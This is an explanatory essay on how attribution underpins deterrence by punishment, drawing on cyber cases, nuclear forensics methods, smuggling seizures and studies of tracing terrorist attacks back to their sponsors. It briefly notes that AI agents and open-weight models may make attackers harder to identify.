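# Tracing the attacker: nuclear forensics, AI-enabled attacks and deterrence by punishment

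## Why does deterrence by punishment depend on knowing who struck?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that he would lose more than he gained. Strategists have traditionally recognised two ways of doing this. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as bombing the attacker's city if he bombs ours. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance with missile defences, or with spare equipment that lets a power company restore electricity within the hour. The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), calls denial "indifferent to attribution", meaning that it works whether or not the attacker can be identified, just as a good lock stops a burglar even if the police never learn his name. Punishment depends on attribution, because an attacker who is sure that nobody will identify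 him has no reason to fear retaliation, however severe.

Attribution is the judgement, held with a stated degree of confidence, of who is responsible for an attack. Cold War strategists could mostly take it for granted because both superpowers could see where missiles came from. Defence against a large nuclear attack was close to hopeless, so, as Nye recounts, denial lost much of its importance and people came to use "deterrence" to mean punishment alone. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote that a missile comes with a "return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Partly for that reason, the Pentagon's cyber strategy of the following year put more weight on defence than on retaliation.

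### System, operator and sponsor

The question "who did it?" can have several correct answers. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes the machine an intrusion came from, the person who launched it and the party ultimately responsible. The same division works for bombs with slightly broader names: the system (the weapon, machine or AI model that did the damage), the operator (whoever ran it) and the sponsor (the state or organisation that ordered or backed it).

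Suppose a nuclear bomb hidden in a shipping container explodes in a port. At the system level, investigators want to know what sort of device it was and where its uranium or plutonium came from. They can learn a good deal of this from the debris, largely by measuring isotopes. At the operator level, they want to know who loaded the container and set off the bomb. At the sponsor level, they want to know which government, if there was one, supplied the bomb or ordered its use. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If the plutonium came from a particular country's reactor, for example, the government could have handed it over or somebody could have stolen it. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) treats laboratory analysis as one contribution to attribution and allows that police work and intelligence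 may matter as much or more.

Lin illustrates all three levels with a real cyber case. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a group of hackers, which it called APT1, that had been stealing information from companies since 2006. At the system level, Mandiant traced large volumes of traffic to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the intruders' remote-control sessions used a keyboard set to simplified Chinese. At the operator level, it built profiles of several individuals by searching the web for email addresses that the hackers had used to register domains, though it was never sure of their real names. At the sponsor level, it named with high confidence Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, whose mission, resources and location all matched the group's. Mandiant conceded, with some irony, that a different secret organisation of Chinese speakers might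 have spent years doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

More evidence would have helped Mandiant, but evidence does not always show who sponsored an attack. Lin imagines an attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang, controls her computer from Greece. The gang's boss is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, the Russian security service, and the officer had complained about the San Francisco facility over dinner two weeks earlier. Even knowing all this, the reader cannot say for certain whether to hold Greece, China, the gang or Russia responsible. A government may conduct hacking itself, direct others to do it, encourage it, tolerate it or fail to stop it. No international rule fixes how far down that list responsibility goes, so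 where to draw the line is a political and legal choice.

What a victim must identify depends on how it means to respond. The address of the attacking machine may be enough to block an attack in progress, but a prosecutor must identify a person. Deterrence between states usually threatens retaliation against a government, which requires knowing who sponsored the attack, and technical evidence alone cannot establish that.

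### Why a missile identifies its sender

A ballistic missile leaves a very hot plume, which the United States watches for with infrared satellites. Together they image the whole Earth every ten seconds, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS. Operators can use the infrared data to work out the missile's type, trajectory and likely point of impact. Each of the main satellites has one sensor that scans continuously and a second that can stare at a chosen region, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Based Infrared System* fact sheet. Radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England also track missiles from the ground. Rules that US Strategic Command set in 2011, summarised in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, require the warning system to give command centres the "who, what,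 when, and where" of an event.

In January 2020 the satellites detected more than a dozen Iranian missiles on their way to American personnel in Iraq. By contrast, in the 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, an unknown enemy fires a single missile at the American Midwest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Is ‘A House of Dynamite’ Realistic?* (2025), judged that scenario "unlikely, though not quite impossible", because officials would know the missile's origin instantly if the radars were working properly.

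Sensors find a launch point, and getting from there to a culprit depends on the convention that states answer for their armed forces. In Lin's example, if a warship from the invented country of Elbonia fires on an American ship, the United States holds Elbonia responsible, and Elbonia must show that its captain had gone rogue. The convention makes sense because, historically, only states could build and use weapons on that scale. When it doesn't hold, the launch point is weaker evidence of who was responsible. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and CSIS suggests that infrared data probably helped analysts estimate the missile's launch point. They had to match that estimate with other intelligence to say who commanded the missile. A nuclear missile fired from a submarine in mid-ocean would also leave some doubt, although only nine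 states have nuclear weapons and fewer can launch them from submarines.

A bomb in a shipping container has no missile plume or trajectory to trace. Satellites can detect the explosion, but its location doesn't show who sent the bomb. According to the National Academies, early warning and the ability to strike back deter an open attack by a nuclear state, but deterring a covert or disguised attack requires the ability to identify whoever is responsible, and the attacker must know that this will happen in good time. Computer intrusions raise the same problem and are probably even harder to trace. Nye points out that a nuclear attack has few suspects and the isotopes in their material are relatively well known, while any number of people can write or buy malicious code.

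AI may make the attacker harder to identify in more cases, as with the container. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little or no human direction. Investigators who have identified the agent may still not know who started it, or whether anyone intended the harm. An open-weight model is one whose files anybody can download and run without the developer seeing its use, so the developer has no records to give investigators. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry in particular that AI will lead to weapons whose origins are very hard to trace, and that attackers will use it to produce disinformation about who was to blame.

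### The arithmetic of a threat

The usual shorthand for rational deterrence, as the reference article *Deterrence theory* gives it, is that the cost of the threatened response times its probability must exceed the benefit of the attack times the probability of success. For the present purpose it helps to break the probability of a response into steps. Somebody has to notice the attack, trace it to the right party, and then actually do something about it. So a threat deters when

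$$p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{traced}} \times p_{\text{answered}} \times C > G$$

where *C* is the cost that the response would impose on the attacker and *G* is the attacker's expected gain (the value of success times its probability). Each chance assumes that the step before it has already happened.

Here are two invented cases. The numbers are illustrations, in arbitrary units, and do not come from any data.

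| | Openly launched missile | Deniable computer intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the response | 100 | 20 |
| Chance that the victim notices | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Chance of tracing the right party | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a response | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Expected cost to the attacker | 81 | 1.6 |
| Does the threat deter? | Yes | No |

In the missile case, with everything else fixed, the chance of tracing could fall from 0.9 to about 0.11 before the expected cost dropped to 10. In the intrusion case, neither perfect tracing nor a guaranteed response would be enough alone. Perfect tracing would only double the expected cost, to 3.2, because the victim still responds just one time in five. A guaranteed response with a 50% chance of tracing would raise it to 8, still below the attacker's gain of 10. Both together would raise it to 16, which is enough. If the victim relied on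 severity alone, the response would have to cost the attacker more than 125. If the victim relied on denial, and the attack would otherwise certainly bring in 10, defences would need to stop more than 84% of attempts to bring the expected gain below 1.6.

Multiplying the chances like this makes the defender's position look better than it is, because the chances are not independent. If a tracing method usually fails, a government has little reason to trust the name it occasionally produces, and a government in doubt will probably respond more mildly or do nothing. The 0.11 in the missile case is therefore too optimistic. The formula also ignores the risk of punishing an innocent party, which fuller game-theoretic models include.

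Nye holds that attribution is a matter of degree and is often good enough for deterrence to work. Egel, Tarini and colleagues are less optimistic. In *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?*, a 2023 RAND Corporation study of cases such as SolarWinds (a hacking campaign that spread through a software company's updates), they conclude that denial is likely to be the only approach that blunts such threats. They add that an adversary's need to stay ambiguous probably limits the scale on which it can use these methods. The two positions are closer than they sound, because half-reliable tracing can support a believable threat of severe punishment but does very little for a mild threat that the victim rarely carries out.

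### What the attacker believes

Every quantity in the formula is the attacker's estimate, made before the attack. A forensic laboratory, however good, therefore deters only attackers who have heard of it, and even a mediocre one might deter quite well if it has a fearsome reputation, at least until someone tests it. Generous and colleagues write that an aggressor is deterred only "if they think they might get caught".

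Uncertainty about attribution also partly helps the defender, because the attacker cannot know how good the other side's forensics and spies are. Lin sees that uncertainty as the basis for deterring hostile acts in cyberspace. Governments try to make use of it. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US secretary of defense, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them and hold them accountable. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 made it a primary objective to tell potential adversaries that American investigators would trace a nuclear attack to whoever was responsible. It is very difficult to tell whether such messages work, since nobody can count the attacks that did not happen, and the National Academies make the same point about nuclear forensics. The audience may also be divided. Nye notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different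 ideas of an acceptable risk.

Research on crime offers better evidence about belief, though it studies individual offenders rather than governments. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed the studies and found that the perceived certainty of punishment influences whether people break rules more than any other factor. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, is more specific and finds that the certainty of being apprehended deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. The formula, by contrast, gives the two equal weight, so doubling the severity has the same effect as doubling the chance of tracing the attacker. If governments respond as individual offenders do, better attribution deters more than the formula predicts and harsher threats deter less. That is a large assumption, because a ministry planning a covert operation has lawyers, analysts and months to think, unlike most individual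 offenders.

### Enough proof to act and enough to persuade

A government deciding in private whom to blame can use all the information it has, including intercepted messages, informants and the history of its quarrels. American intelligence analysts rate their confidence in such judgements as low, moderate or high, and their own guidelines warn that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. Policymakers often have to act with less confidence than that. Lin proposes judging their decisions by whether they are reasonable given everything the policymakers know. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and may exclude improperly gathered evidence. Courts that judge disputes between states have sometimes accepted weaker proof. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain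 to rely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would be.

Allies and the public set their own standards of proof. During the Cuban missile crisis, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, offered to show Charles de Gaulle the aerial photographs of Soviet missiles. De Gaulle declined, saying the American president's word was good enough. Lin doubts that this would happen now, after the false claims about Iraqi weapons and Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance. A government that is certain who attacked but cannot show why may find its allies unwilling to join sanctions and its voters opposed to anything stronger. This weakens deterrence, because an attacker can anticipate that opposition and judge a response less likely.

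The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows that a government may have to reveal how it identified an attacker to convince others. The US government blamed North Korea and at first tried to avoid disclosing how it knew. Security experts were openly sceptical, and some thought a disgruntled employee more likely. Nye reports that the doubts eased after a leak to the press suggested that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. The leak could also have alerted North Korea to that access.

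## How does nuclear forensics trace a bomb or its material?

Nuclear forensics is the analysis of nuclear material, debris and signals to find their origin and history. Most of its evidence is physical, unlike the intelligence in the Sony case, and any well-equipped laboratory with a piece of the same material can check the result. After a nuclear explosion, fallout would carry the evidence across borders whether or not the victim wanted to share it. Laboratories in many countries would then do their own analyses, according to *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 assessment by a working group that the American Physical Society ran jointly with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Several of the group's members had spent their careers at the weapons laboratories.

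Most nuclear forensics cases so far have involved smuggled material. Seizures began in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up. *Nonproliferation Nuclear Forensics* (Hutcheon, Kristo and Knight, 2015) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded more than 2,150 trafficking incidents between 1993 and 2011. More than 400 involved nuclear material, mainly uranium of little use for a bomb. Only about 16 involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials that bombs need.

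### Uranium and plutonium isotopes

Atoms of the same element can differ in mass, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction much more readily, so makers of fuel and weapons raise its share, a process called enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few per cent. Uranium enriched above 20% is considered highly enriched, and weapons typically use around 90%. Investigators can measure the proportions with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass and counts them, and so get a fair idea of what the uranium was for.

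Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature. It forms in a reactor when an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, which happens roughly one time in seven. If a sample contains a measurable amount, somebody has run the uranium in a reactor and then chemically recovered it from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing. The American Physical Society and AAAS group calculated that uranium enriched to 93% would contain about 1.3% uranium-236 if it had been recovered from a plutonium-producing reactor, and none if it was fresh. Finding 1.3% would suggest that the country that made the material also had a plutonium programme. That shortens the list of suspects only partly, because the United States and Russia made most of their stocks from recovered uranium.

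Other features of uranium are less helpful. The group found that the enrichment process largely removes the differences between the traces left by the two main methods, gas centrifuges and the older gaseous diffusion. The share of uranium-234 in ore varies by about 10% either way with local geology, but two ores from one region can differ as much as ores from different regions, and enrichment would probably destroy this signature anyway.

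Plutonium is usually more revealing. Reactors make it when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns, within days, into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, -241 and -242, so the ratio of plutonium-242 to plutonium-240 indicates how long and how intensely the reactor irradiated the fuel. Weapon makers want mostly plutonium-239, so they take the fuel out early. The share of plutonium-238 indicates how fast the neutrons were moving, which depends on the type of reactor.

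To test how well these ratios identify a reactor type, the group modelled plutonium from several types, with the plutonium-239 share fixed at 93.8%. The results could distinguish between fast reactors, ordinary water-cooled power reactors and reactors running on natural uranium. Within the natural-uranium group, they could also identify the British Calder Hall design, which North Korea also used. But the results were virtually identical for the Hanford type, built by the United States and copied closely by Russia and China, and for a Canadian design that India and Pakistan used. An analyst relying only on the isotope calculations might therefore be unable to tell American plutonium from Pakistani. Real samples would probably be easier to tell apart, because they would reflect details missing from the model, such as how long each operator left the fuel in the reactor.

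### Impurities and particle shape

Seized material also carries traces of how it was made. Iron and chromium can come from stainless steel tools, and calcium or chlorine from a water-based cleaning process. Tributyl phosphate, a solvent, suggests reprocessing. Makers add gallium to plutonium to keep the metal in a stable form. The dimensions of a fuel pellet are often specific to one type of reactor, and the sizes of the grains in a uranium powder depend on the process that made it.

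Some clues are geographical. The ratio of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 varies around the world, so the oxygen in a uranium oxide pellet might show roughly where it was made. Lead isotope ratios also vary by place. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007), one of two American laboratories that receive nuclear evidence for the FBI, also looks for pollen, dust and cloth fibres that a package picks up as it moves, which it calls "route materials".

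Measuring a sample as a whole can hide differences between its particles. European recyclers have found steel scrap contaminated with highly enriched uranium. Smith (2021), in *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination*, reports that bulk measurements put the enrichment at no more than about 28%, which would be unusual for a weapon. When scientists vaporised individual particles with a laser and measured each one, they found some with 94.4% uranium-235. The scrap had presumably picked up uranium from more than one source, and the bulk measurements had averaged the different enrichments.

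### Dating the material

Radioactive decay gives the material a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, a different element, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. When a plant purifies plutonium it removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from nothing. Suppose the purified batch holds $N_0$ atoms of plutonium-241. After *t* years, $N_0e^{-\lambda t}$ of them remain and the rest have become americium, so the ratio of americium-241 atoms to plutonium-241 atoms is

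$$R = \frac{N_0 - N_0e^{-\lambda t}}{N_0e^{-\lambda t}} = e^{\lambda t} - 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t = \frac{\ln(1+R)}{\lambda}$$

The decay constant λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life, or about 0.0485 per year. If a laboratory finds one atom of americium-241 for every two of plutonium-241, *R* is 0.5 and the age is 0.405/0.0485, or about 8.4 years. This age is the time since the last purification, so it does not show when a reactor made the plutonium or when anybody stole it.

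The formula ignores the decay of americium itself, which is slow enough that the error in this example is under three weeks. It also assumes that nobody has added or removed either element since purification. The most troublesome assumption is that the purification was complete. If the plant left behind americium equal to 5% of the plutonium-241, the material would look about a year older than it is, whatever its true age. According to the American Physical Society and AAAS, the americium clock often overestimates the age of American weapon-grade plutonium, and the only reasonable explanation is leftover americium.

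Analysts catch such errors by comparing the dates given by different pairs of parent isotope and decay product. Each plutonium isotope decays at its own rate, several of them into isotopes of uranium, and a sample of mixed uranium and plutonium can contain as many as a dozen independent pairs. If they all give the same date, the purification was probably thorough and the date is probably right. If only the americium pair gives a different date, the cause is probably leftover americium.

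Pure uranium is harder to date because it decays slowly. One common method measures the thorium-230 produced by the decay of uranium-234, which has a half-life of 245,000 years. After a decade there are only about 28 atoms of thorium-230 for every million of uranium-234, and uranium-234 makes up only around 1% of highly enriched uranium. Good laboratories can still date a few grams to within a couple of months.

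### The Bulgarian seizure

On 29 May 1999, border officers at Ruse, on the Danube in northern Bulgaria, stopped a driver during the night and thought he was behaving suspiciously. According to Smith, they searched the car and found a lead cylinder full of yellow wax and a document in Cyrillic describing the goods. Inside the wax was a sealed glass ampoule holding about four grams of fine black powder. The driver said he had taken it to Turkey for a buyer and was on his way back after the sale fell through.

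Bulgarian scientists established that the powder was uranium oxide enriched to more than 20%, and in 2000 Bulgaria arranged for American national laboratories to study it. Smith's earlier paper, *Chemical and Isotopic Signatures for Transboundary Nuclear Source and Route Attribution*, reports that 72.7% of the uranium atoms were uranium-235 and 12.1% were uranium-236. (His 2021 chapter gives 72.2% for uranium-235, probably by mistake, since it treats this sample as a close match for two others at 72.6% and 72.7%.) The powder also contained traces of plutonium, some leftover fission products such as caesium-137, and raised levels of sulphur, chlorine and bromine. All of this suggested reprocessed reactor fuel. The decay clocks put the last purification in October 1993, give or take 50 days.

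The uranium-236 content, 12%, is about nine times what recycled fuel from a plutonium-producing reactor would give. If one in seven neutrons absorbed by uranium-235 makes uranium-236, then making 12 atoms of uranium-236 used up about 84 atoms of uranium-235. Adding the 73 atoms of uranium-235 that remained gives about 157 at the start, alongside some 15 atoms of other uranium isotopes. The original fuel was therefore probably about 90% uranium-235, and the reactor consumed roughly half of that before somebody reprocessed the fuel. Few kinds of reactor use such fuel, and they are chiefly research reactors, naval reactors and certain reactors built to produce weapon materials. This rough estimate of the original fuel ignores smaller effects and assumes that nobody blended the uranium afterwards.

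The packaging also gave clues to the uranium's origin. The wax contained barium chromate, a pigment rarely used in North America. The wood fibres in a paper label came from trees that do not grow there, and the lead did not match American ores. Smith concludes that the uranium probably came from an industrial plant in the former Soviet Union.

Two later seizures turned up what looks like the same material. French police arrested smugglers in Paris in 2001, and Moldovan police caught another group in a sting operation in Chisinau in 2011. Both groups had glass ampoules in yellow wax inside lead containers much like the one from Ruse.

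| | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 | Chisinau, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of powder | about 4 g | about 0.5 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.7% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Last purified | October 1993 (± 50 days) | November 1994 (± 100 days) | December 1992 (± 1 year) |

The isotopes are so unusual, and the packaging so similar, that coincidence is very unlikely. The dates for Ruse and Paris differ by 13 months, well beyond the stated uncertainties, and Smith suggests the samples came from different production batches. He thinks a network of sellers and middlemen may have operated for more than a decade. In each case the smugglers offered their few grams as a sample of a much larger stock.

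Despite this work, nobody has publicly established which plant lost the uranium, or whether it disappeared all at once or gradually. Bulgaria had no law in 1999 against possessing nuclear material without permission, so the court convicted the driver of breaking customs rules and released him for time served, with a reduced fine.

### Why a match needs a library

Investigators could link the Ruse powder to the Paris powder because they had both. To link either one to a plant, they would have needed a sample from that plant, or at least its records. Hutcheon and colleagues distinguish comparative signatures, in which analysts match an unknown sample with known ones, from predictive signatures, in which they calculate what a given process should produce. When a country will not share its material, analysts can only use prediction. As the plutonium models showed, prediction can identify a type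 of reactor but still leave several countries that built that type as possible sources.

Laboratories collect samples and data for comparison from as many producers as they can. Livermore signed a five-year agreement in January 2006 with Kazakhstan's national nuclear company, which supplied uranium ore and production data, and Tajikistan agreed to a similar arrangement that year. Physical samples are more useful than data because a laboratory can test them again years later, with a better instrument or for an impurity that nobody had thought to measure.

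Reference data are poorest for weapon material, where they matter most. The IAEA keeps data on civilian nuclear material, but its databases contain nothing on weapon stockpiles. Russia treats the isotopic composition of its weapon-grade plutonium as secret. The National Academies found in 2021 that American scientists were still filling their databases and archives. As a partial solution, each country could keep a library of its own material and check any sample that turns up against it. The country would not have to open its records to others, but they would have to trust its answer.

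Suppose that 40 plants could have made a seized powder and that a library covers 30 of them. If only one of the 30 matches, investigators can rule out the other 29 with some confidence. The match is a strong lead, but any of the ten missing plants might have matched just as well. Hutcheon and colleagues describe the work as a process of elimination in which analysts test each remaining explanation with a new measurement, and they concede that this rarely leaves a single explanation.

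### Blind exercises

The best public test of these methods is a series of exercises run by the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, an informal association of scientists, police officers and regulators formed in the mid-1990s. The organisers choose material whose history they know, present it as evidence in an invented smuggling case and ask laboratories around the world to identify it. They use real products of the nuclear industry because, as *Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Exercise Task Group* explains, purified laboratory standards would lack the unevenness that real processes leave behind, which is often the best clue.

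The exercises have become larger and harder. *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques* covers the fourth, in which laboratories from 16 countries or international organisations examined three samples of low-enriched uranium oxide. The organisers chose samples with very similar isotopes to see how small a difference the instruments could detect. A second paper with the same title, by Taylor, Higginson and colleagues (2019), describes the fifth exercise, which drew laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organisation. One of its stated aims was to find the limits of measuring isotopes in bulk. The laboratories had to decide whether samples could share an origin, and to report their conclusions in a common format so that a detective in one country would understand a chemist in another. The sixth, in 2018 and 2019, included items contaminated with both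 uranium and plutonium. Laboratories in nearly two dozen countries took part, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2022), which helps to run the series.

The eighth and latest round, Exercise Red Tutu, finished in May 2026. PNNL (2026) calls it the largest yet, with 27 laboratories from 26 countries and the European Commission, along with 17 law enforcement agencies. Police took part because evidence from a contaminated crime scene is useless in court if nobody can show who handled it.

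Outsiders cannot easily learn how often the laboratories get the answer wrong. The working group aims to publish a summary of each exercise and keeps individual laboratories' results confidential. This probably encourages weaker laboratories to join, but it also means that a government presented with another country's finding cannot look up the record of the laboratory that produced it. The materials in the published exercises, such as uranium metal and plutonium oxide, resemble what police seize from smugglers, so they are poor practice for analysing what is left after a bomb goes off.

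### After an explosion

A nuclear explosion vaporises the bomb and destroys the grain shapes, the wax and most of the other evidence that helped at Ruse. Isotopes survive, in altered proportions. The vapour condenses onto dust and melted rock. Some of this debris stays in the crater, some comes down as fallout and some drifts away in the cloud. Collectors would mostly sample fallout and the cloud, since the crater would be too radioactive to approach for a while. The American Physical Society and AAAS group estimated that they would need only a billionth of the fission products, or a few hundred nanograms.

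The debris contains three useful kinds of material. The first is unburnt fuel, which even a good bomb leaves in large amounts. From it, investigators can tell whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium and, after correcting for the explosion's effects, which isotopes it contained. Fission products, the fragments of atoms that split, show how much of the fuel burned, and their mixture differs somewhat between uranium and plutonium. Activated materials, which the bomb's neutrons have made radioactive, can show what else the device contained and how energetic the neutrons were. For instance, very fast neutrons turn uranium-238 into uranium-237 by knocking out a neutron. A lot of uranium-237, or the presence of tritium, would point towards a thermonuclear weapon, which gets part of its energy from fusion.

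Investigators can't collect all the debris, so they rely on ratios. In a hypothetical case, a sample contains the products of one fission for every five plutonium atoms that did not split. This means one-sixth of the plutonium split, however small the sample. If seismometers put the yield at 10 kilotons, equal to 10,000 tons of TNT, the mass of plutonium can be estimated too. A kiloton takes the complete fission of about 57 grams of fuel, so 570 grams split and the bomb held about 3.4 kilograms of plutonium. This assumes that all the fission took place in the plutonium, but in a real bomb a surrounding layer of uranium may contribute. A crude device would usually split a smaller fraction of its fuel than a sophisticated one, so the fraction is a hint about who could have built it.

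The elements in the cloud from a nuclear explosion condense at different times. Those with high boiling points solidify first and tend to fall sooner, while volatile ones stay in the cloud longer. A sample of fallout alone would therefore give the wrong ratios of elements, so analysts combine several samples from different places.

Working out the bomb's design takes longest. The computer programs at the weapons laboratories start from a design and predict the explosion, but investigators need to infer the design from the debris. They try a candidate design, compare the predicted debris with the real debris, adjust the design and try again. The group recommended calculating results for many candidate designs in advance, so that analysts could look for a match straight away. Countries that have tested weapons can also compare the debris with records from their own tests and from foreign tests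 they monitored, a practice that goes back to the first Soviet explosion in 1949.

The group's 2008 estimates of when the answers would arrive were as follows.

| Question | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Was the explosion nuclear? | An hour or less |
| How large was it? | Hours |
| Was the fuel uranium or plutonium? | Hours to days |
| What was its isotopic composition? | Several days after samples reach a laboratory |
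| How old was the fuel, and how did somebody produce it? | A week to months |
| What was the design? | Weeks to months |

These times assume that trained people can reach the site promptly and that aircraft are available to carry the samples. The times have probably shortened since. The National Academies reported in 2021 that the timeline had improved over the previous decade, partly because the Air Force centre responsible for collecting debris reviewed its tasks and found some it could run at the same time.

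Finding plutonium on the second day would exclude many possible sources. In 2008 seven countries had exploded plutonium bombs and six more held enough separated plutonium to make one, whereas over 40 had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon. The finding would also tell search teams which kind of radiation to look for if they feared a second bomb. But the group warned that some early findings would need revision as better data came in, so a president could be under pressure to name a culprit weeks before the laboratories had worked out the bomb's design.

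## How certain is nuclear attribution, and does it deter?

Even if laboratories match the plutonium in the debris to one country's reactor, the president doesn't know whether that country's government ordered the attack, a general or scientist secretly sold the plutonium, or thieves stole it.

### The producer may not be the culprit

In the mid-1960s American officials realised that a uranium plant in Pennsylvania was missing hundreds of pounds of weapon-grade uranium. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) recounts that some US intelligence officials argued it had gone to Israel's weapons programme. If somebody had exploded a bomb made from that uranium, even perfect forensics would have traced it to the Pennsylvania plant rather than to the attacker.

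The uranium that Moldovan police seized in 2011 very likely came from Russia, according to Global Security Review. But few people would conclude from this that the Kremlin ordered the sale of four grams of powder in Chisinau.

Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, holds that even perfect physical tracing would almost never show for certain whether a country's leaders had authorised a transfer. Probability theory shows why. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the government handed the material over, *T* the hypothesis that somebody stole it, and *E* some new piece of evidence. Then

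$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid T)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(T)}$$

Stolen plutonium has the same isotopes as plutonium that a government gave away, so a laboratory match is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1). An analyst who thought theft three times as likely as a handover before the match should still think so afterwards.

Other evidence can change the odds. Levi gives the example of timing, since a transfer during a crisis is more likely to be deliberate than one in quiet times. If the analyst judges crisis timing to be six times as likely under a handover as under a theft (an invented number), the odds go from three to one for theft to two to one for a handover. That makes the probability of guilt 67%, which is too uncertain to be a good basis for bombing a country.

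### From the terrorists to their sponsor

The most optimistic case for nuclear attribution hardly relies on laboratories. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, asked whether a government could pass a bomb to a terrorist group and stay anonymous. They had no nuclear attacks to study, so they used conventional ones. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who’s afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013), they took a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008 and counted how often the perpetrators were identified.

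Leah's *Article Review 25* (2013) notes that the overall attribution rate was only 40 to 45%, depending on how the cases are coded. The rate rose steeply with the number of deaths. The figure for the smallest attacks in the table below comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The count behind the 97% comes from *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a blog post in which Lieber and Press explained their article.

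| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| All | 40–45% |
| Killed 0 to 4 people | 40% |
| Killed about 100 or more, anywhere | 73% |
| Killed 10 or more, on the territory of the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

The 97% figure uses a lower death threshold than the 73% figure, so the difference reflects where the attacks happened, not how deadly they were. The 97% figure is also based on just 37 attacks. A standard 95% confidence interval for 36 out of 37 runs from about 86% to nearly 100%, and applying that range to the next attack assumes it will resemble the earlier ones.

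These rates only get investigators as far as the terrorist group. To get from the group to a government, Lieber and Press reason about whom a government would trust with a nuclear weapon. It would want a group with a long record of competence and secrecy and a long relationship with the government itself, and those are the groups whose sponsors intelligence agencies already know. Most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism in 2013, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. (The United States put North Korea back on its own list of state sponsors in 2017, so an American investigator would now start with at least two names.)

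It is less clear what the 97% measures. A reader of the blog post asked how many of the attributions rested on the terrorists' own admissions. In an earlier reply, Press had noted that the United States firmly attributed the September 11 attacks to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them. That is a good example of attribution without an admission, but it is only one case. Many groups want credit for their attacks, whereas a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would have good reason to keep quiet. On the other hand, the investigation of a nuclear attack would be far larger than any before it, and countries under suspicion would be keen to help. Iran and Pakistan gave the United States intelligence after 2001.

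The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the argument about deliberate handovers but thinks they were never the main danger, because terrorists are more likely to steal highly enriched uranium and build a crude bomb themselves. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of this uranium in 2013, and the amount needed for one bomb is small enough to go unnoticed within the accounting errors. After such a theft, there is no sponsor to find, and only the terrorists are left to deter. Leah makes a related point about individuals, citing A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

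Another reader asked Press about governments that do not control their own security services. Part of the Pakistani state may have sheltered Osama bin Laden, yet American retribution was limited. Could a government sponsor an attack and then blame a few expendable officers? Press replied by imagining an adviser who proposes this plan to Iran's supreme leader. He predicted that the adviser would be hanged, because no leader could count on so much mercy from an enemy that had just lost two cities. This is a convincing reason not to try the plan, but it also has an alarming implication: a government that really had lost control of a bomb could not count on mercy either.

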